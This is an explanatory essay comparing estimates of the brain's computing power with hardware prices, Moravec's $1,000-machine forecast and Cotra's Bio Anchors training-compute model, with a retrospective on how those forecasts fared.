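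Carlsmith's estimate warrants caution. He assumed that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy, and said that his choice of experts might have favored low estimates. He was also estimating how much computing would be sufficient, which may differ from how much the brain does.

He put little weight on the TEPS estimate because he had not investigated it much. One of his concerns was that the balance between communication and computation differs between tasks and has changed over time in computers. The constraints on evolution also differed from those on chip designers.

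Christiano, who had worked on the TEPS estimate, gave Carlsmith another comparison based on communication. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. A V100 moves 10 times as much within the chip and 300 times as much to other chips. If the brain is no better at computing than at communicating, it does no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of the low end of the TEPS estimate, so estimates of the brain's computing power based on communication can differ widely.

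Memory could be a bigger obstacle than speed. Carlsmith noted that if each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses stores about one byte, storing it all would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which would cost $30 million to $300 million at $10,000 each. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an online essay, argues that the brain has learned far less than this, at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes), and concludes that a retail gaming card would probably be plenty for human-level AI.

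### A direct test of communication

Pricing TEPS directly avoids the doubtful conversion to FLOP/s. It also tests AI Impacts' 2015 forecast that the cost of the brain's 18 to 640 trillion TEPS would fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

The record has risen a lot since then. In June 2025, Fugaku topped the Graph500 list for the eleventh time in a row, according to RIKEN (2025), the institute that runs Fugaku. Nvidia then doubled Fugaku's record to 410 trillion TEPS, using 8,192 H100s in a Dallas data center. The Dallas machine was still first in June 2026, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings from Japan's science ministry, MEXT.

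Epoch AI's price for the H100 gives a rough cost, again assuming that hardware lasts three years:

- 8,192 chips × $26,000 = $213 million.
- $213 million ÷ 26,300 hours = $8,100 an hour for 410 trillion TEPS, or about $20 an hour for each trillion.
- 18 to 640 trillion TEPS therefore cost about $360 to $12,600 an hour.

Hardware that matches the brain's TEPS still costs about 4 to 126 times as much as a $100-an-hour worker, even before counting servers, networking and electricity. Newer chips might narrow the gap. The GB300 offers 2.3 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the H100, and if its TEPS per dollar improved by as much, the low estimate would fall to about $150 an hour. AI Impacts' early date of 2022 has therefore passed without the price reaching $100 an hour, though there is still time before 2029.

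The forecast assumed a pace that would make TEPS more than 300 times cheaper in a decade. AI Impacts put the 2015 price at $11,000 per billion TEPS. The chips in the Dallas machine cost about $520 per billion TEPS, only 21 times cheaper. At this slower pace, the low estimate for the brain would reach $100 an hour in about 2030 and the high one in about 2042.

This result differs from that of the FLOP/s test, in which the average chip is already near the top of the range. The machines in AI Impacts' sample did about 530 FLOP/s for every TEPS. The Dallas machine does about 20,000 if its FLOP/s are measured at 16-bit precision. Chip designers have improved low-precision arithmetic much faster than the ability to follow links through a large network, so hardware can now match the brain's estimated FLOP/s without coming close to its TEPS.

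The better test depends on what limits a brain's performance. If the limit is communication, as AI Impacts suspected, the TEPS test is better, and by that test affordable hardware has not yet reached the brain's level. Christiano's comparison in bytes supports the opposite conclusion. The TEPS benchmark may also be too hard, because its links are random, while many of the brain's connections are probably short and easier for a computer to handle.

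The size of the network also matters, because much smaller networks are far easier to search. The record run used a network with 2.2 trillion points but only 35 trillion links. The brain has five to nine times as many synapses as that network had links. Graph500 lists Raziel, a single machine in Haifa, at 1.7 trillion TEPS on a network of about 270 million points, less than 1% of the brain's number of neurons. Eleven such machines would add up to the low estimate for the brain, but they would not be searching one connected network.

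### Moravec's $1,000 machine

Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 "brain" in the 2020s has held up well. The RTX 3080 went on sale for $699 in September 2020. At 32-bit precision, it had almost exactly the speed he required, which is 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s by Grace's conversion. $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,600 in 2020, which left about $900 for the rest of the computer.

The conversion from MIPS is the weakest part of this check and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If matching Moravec's estimate of the brain takes ten times as many FLOP/s, the date moves about eight years later on Epoch AI's longer trend, to around 2028, which is still in the 2020s. A graphics card also reaches full speed only when it can do many similar operations at once, which suits the vision programs Moravec started from but not every program.

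The card had 10 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than the gaming-card essay's upper figure for what a brain has learned. If every synapse needs its own byte, matching the brain would take at least 10,000 times as much memory.

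## How does Bio Anchors use the brain differently, and how did its forecast fare?

AI Impacts estimated the price of running a computer as powerful as a brain, but that computer also needs software before it can do a person's work. Developers now create such software mainly by training a model, which means a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers (its parameters) until the model performs well. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model of roughly the brain's size, and when someone could afford it. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's study. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would raise world economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

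Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's. She assumed a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because human designs are probably less efficient than the brain. AI Impacts needed only hardware prices to get from the brain's FLOP/s to a date, but Cotra also had to estimate how long the model would take to learn.

### Why training costs more than running

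A simple example shows how far apart the two costs can be. Suppose a dollar buys 10^10 FLOP/s, which is within AI Impacts' target range, and the hardware lasts three years, or about 10^8 seconds. Each dollar then buys 10^10 × 10^8 = 10^18 FLOP in total. If the chips always run at full speed and cost nothing to power:

- Running a brain-sized computer (10^15 FLOP/s) for three years takes 10^23 FLOP and costs $100,000.
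- Repeating all the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, takes 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million.
- A training run of 10^30 FLOP costs $1 trillion.

Hardware that matches the brain can therefore be cheap to run long before anyone can afford such a training run. If chips keep improving at the 49% a year that Epoch AI recently estimated, cheaper hardware alone would cut the training run's cost from a trillion dollars to a billion in about 17 years.

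The gap would be small if AI learned as efficiently as a child, but Cotra doubted that it would. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also drew on Christiano's brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, which is the part of the analogy that corresponds to training a model rather than running it.

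### Six estimates of training compute

Three of Cotra's six estimates, or "anchors", assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size. She calculated their training compute from this formula:

training FLOP = model's FLOP/s × horizon length × number of examples

The horizon length is how much experience, measured in seconds at human speed, the model needs for each useful example. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to master new skills over several months may have to practice that long before anyone can tell how well it did.

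The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, though not quite in proportion. Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, her median works out at about 10^14 examples:

10^16 FLOP/s × 32,000 seconds × 10^14 examples = about 3 × 10^34 FLOP

The table lists her medians and the probability she gave each anchor. The last column prices the training at 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

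| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% | $10 billion |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% | $10 trillion |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | $3,000 trillion |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | $30,000 trillion |
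| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% | $10^20 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | $10^23 |

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It moves the estimate for a brain-sized network from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, a factor of ten million. AI Impacts' range for the brain was only 34-fold, so a better brain estimate would do little to narrow Cotra's forecast.

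For the Evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor's nervous system was about as simple as that of a nematode, a tiny worm. If each ancestor does 10,000 FLOP/s and 10^21 are alive at any time, they do 10^25 FLOP/s in total. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, which brings the total over evolution to about 10^41 FLOP. She thought developers would probably need less computation, since evolution wasn't designed to save it, and included the anchor as a very high estimate.

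For the Lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10^24 FLOP by 1,000 to allow for less efficient learning. She then raised the median tenfold, to 10^28, because AlphaStar had already used about 10^23 FLOP, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. Grace had made a similar argument about Moravec's estimate, noting that cheap hardware had not yet brought a robot revolution.

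### From training compute to a date

Nobody could pay most of the prices in the table, but those prices are based on 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable: developers would spend more, hardware would get cheaper, and better algorithms would need less computation. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she assumed spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow, with spending capped at 1% of GDP. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year.

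In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her overall forecast had been a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's forecast as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux". By August 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040.

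### Does the brain tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that forecasts of this kind had never worked. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he used an imaginary conversation with Moravec to argue that the date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the growth of computing power, but they can't easily measure knowledge about minds, and they know almost nothing about how much hardware a given advance would save. He therefore argued that a chart of computing power alone can't give a date.

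Yudkowsky was also confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, so the brain can do only about 100 steps in a row in the time it takes to recognize something, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row, and some problems take far fewer operations when the steps are done in sequence. Neurons are also noisy, and he put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the theoretical minimum for its computation.

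This is a good reason not to treat the brain's FLOP/s as a minimum for AI, but it doesn't show when anyone will know how to use less. Developers also give up part of the chip's speed advantage because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, they too run many operations at once to get results sooner.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has also worked on AI forecasting, defended the focus on hardware in another comment on the post. He thought hardware explained more of AI's progress and deserved more of a forecaster's attention, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort on AI by only a few. He also thought the dialogue was unfair to Moravec. Hardware prices had fallen more slowly than Moravec expected, and AI was years behind his forecasts. But an AI boom that relied on heavy computation had come at roughly the level of computing power he had pointed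 to, when researchers could cheaply use about as much as a brain has.

In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano commented on Yudkowsky's post that this was probably a misreading. In the passage Christiano quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. This fits Moravec's later account of his predictions.

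Shulman's point about human effort is less convincing. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that even a fixed number of researchers keep making discoveries, so slow growth in their number doesn't mean that algorithms have mattered little. Christiano's figures for chess support both sides. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computing if it had modern software, or for less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But the old programs basically couldn't reach the 2015 standard with any amount of hardware, so software mattered more for that level of play.

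Yudkowsky's objection applies to anyone who treats AI Impacts' date as a forecast of human-level AI, because the page doesn't cover how fast software improves or how much hardware those improvements save. The objection doesn't affect the calculation itself, which only estimates when the hardware becomes affordable.

Shulman's defense fits Moravec's $1,000 target better than AI Impacts' $2.6 million budget. Researchers need far more computing to develop an AI than to run one copy of it. Once hardware equivalent to one brain costs $1,000, $2.6 million buys the equivalent of 2,600 brains. In three years, that hardware can do as much computation as about 240 brains do from birth to age 32. Cotra's Lifetime anchor allowed for 1,000 such lifetimes of computation before she raised it. Moravec's low price may therefore be a better guide to when developers can afford the training than to when one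 machine can replace a worker.

### What Cotra got wrong

It is too early to check Bio Anchors' median of 2050, but in February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander checked the growth rates behind it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Alexander found that it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

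Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, so a developer could get the same result a year later with a third of the computation. That explains a factor of 2.3 in the threefold gap. Much of the rest probably came from longer training runs, which she had not included. She was close on spending and hardware prices, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centers.

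Astral Codex Ten traces the mistake to a single study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, which means it halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra chose a lower rate because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark, while progress toward transformative AI was harder to measure. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since the study's own rate was already far below 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

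Errors in a growth rate compound quickly. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude higher. Effective compute would reach that anchor in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

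By the same arithmetic, effective compute reaches about 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2026, compared with 2 × 10^26 at Cotra's rate. It has passed the median for the Lifetime anchor, but economic growth has not jumped to 30% a year. This counts somewhat against that anchor, though half its probability lay above the median. The short-horizon anchor, at 10^31, is about two years away.

Alexander thought the short-horizon anchor was already ruled out, because AI could do tasks that take people hours and was still not transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the time a model needs to get feedback in training, which may be much less than the time needed for tasks it can do afterward. She had suggested that skills learned over short periods might carry over to longer ones. So progress on long tasks is no reason to reject the anchor, and could even support it.

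Alexander took his growth rates from a 2025 report card by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Crox was updating a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Bio Anchors and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Crox estimated that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Alexander says the new growth rates moved the model's forecast to 2030, but Crox says they moved the date for AI that can do all economically valuable tasks only from 2040 to late 2034.

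To reach 2030, Crox also had to cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He made this cut because he thought AI systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, an estimate he found hard to base on evidence. The cut alone would have brought the date forward to 2032. Given the better growth data, Cotra's and Davidson's dates were probably too late, but the 2030 date also depends on a guess about what AI could do in 2024.

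The errors also don't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky. He had expected researchers to find a new approach well before 2050 if the current one was too slow. Astral Codex Ten credits him with correctly predicting an earlier date, but researchers have not made such a switch so far. Cotra's method of measuring progress in effective compute has held up better than her numbers.

### Algorithms against hardware

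Algorithms have recently improved much faster than chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given result falls tenfold in about two years. Chips that improve by 49% a year take almost six years to deliver ten times as much computation for the same money. Crox gives a range of 35% to 60% a year for hardware, and algorithms improve much faster even than the top of that range.

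Some estimates of algorithmic progress are even higher. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates that software improves by a factor of about 4 a year, or perhaps 6.3 if inventions that help large models more than small ones are included. These figures are much less certain than chip prices. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* notes that an improvement may not carry over from one generation of models to the next, and that the measure's assumption that algorithms simply multiply the value of computation may be wrong.

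Better algorithms also make AI cheaper to run, which matters more for AI Impacts' question. The price of a given score on leading benchmarks has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Algorithms account for about a factor of three a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. But running the most advanced models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they are larger and do more reasoning.

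AI Impacts' formula leaves out these savings because it holds the brain's FLOP/s fixed. It allows 4 to 16 years for a tenfold improvement in hardware. If software that could do a person's job needed a third as much computation each year as the year before, two years of software progress would lower its cost about as much. This can only happen once such software exists, because making AI's existing abilities cheaper doesn't give it new ones.

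AI's abilities have also grown quickly. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten cited measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, as showing that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through tasks that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a day.
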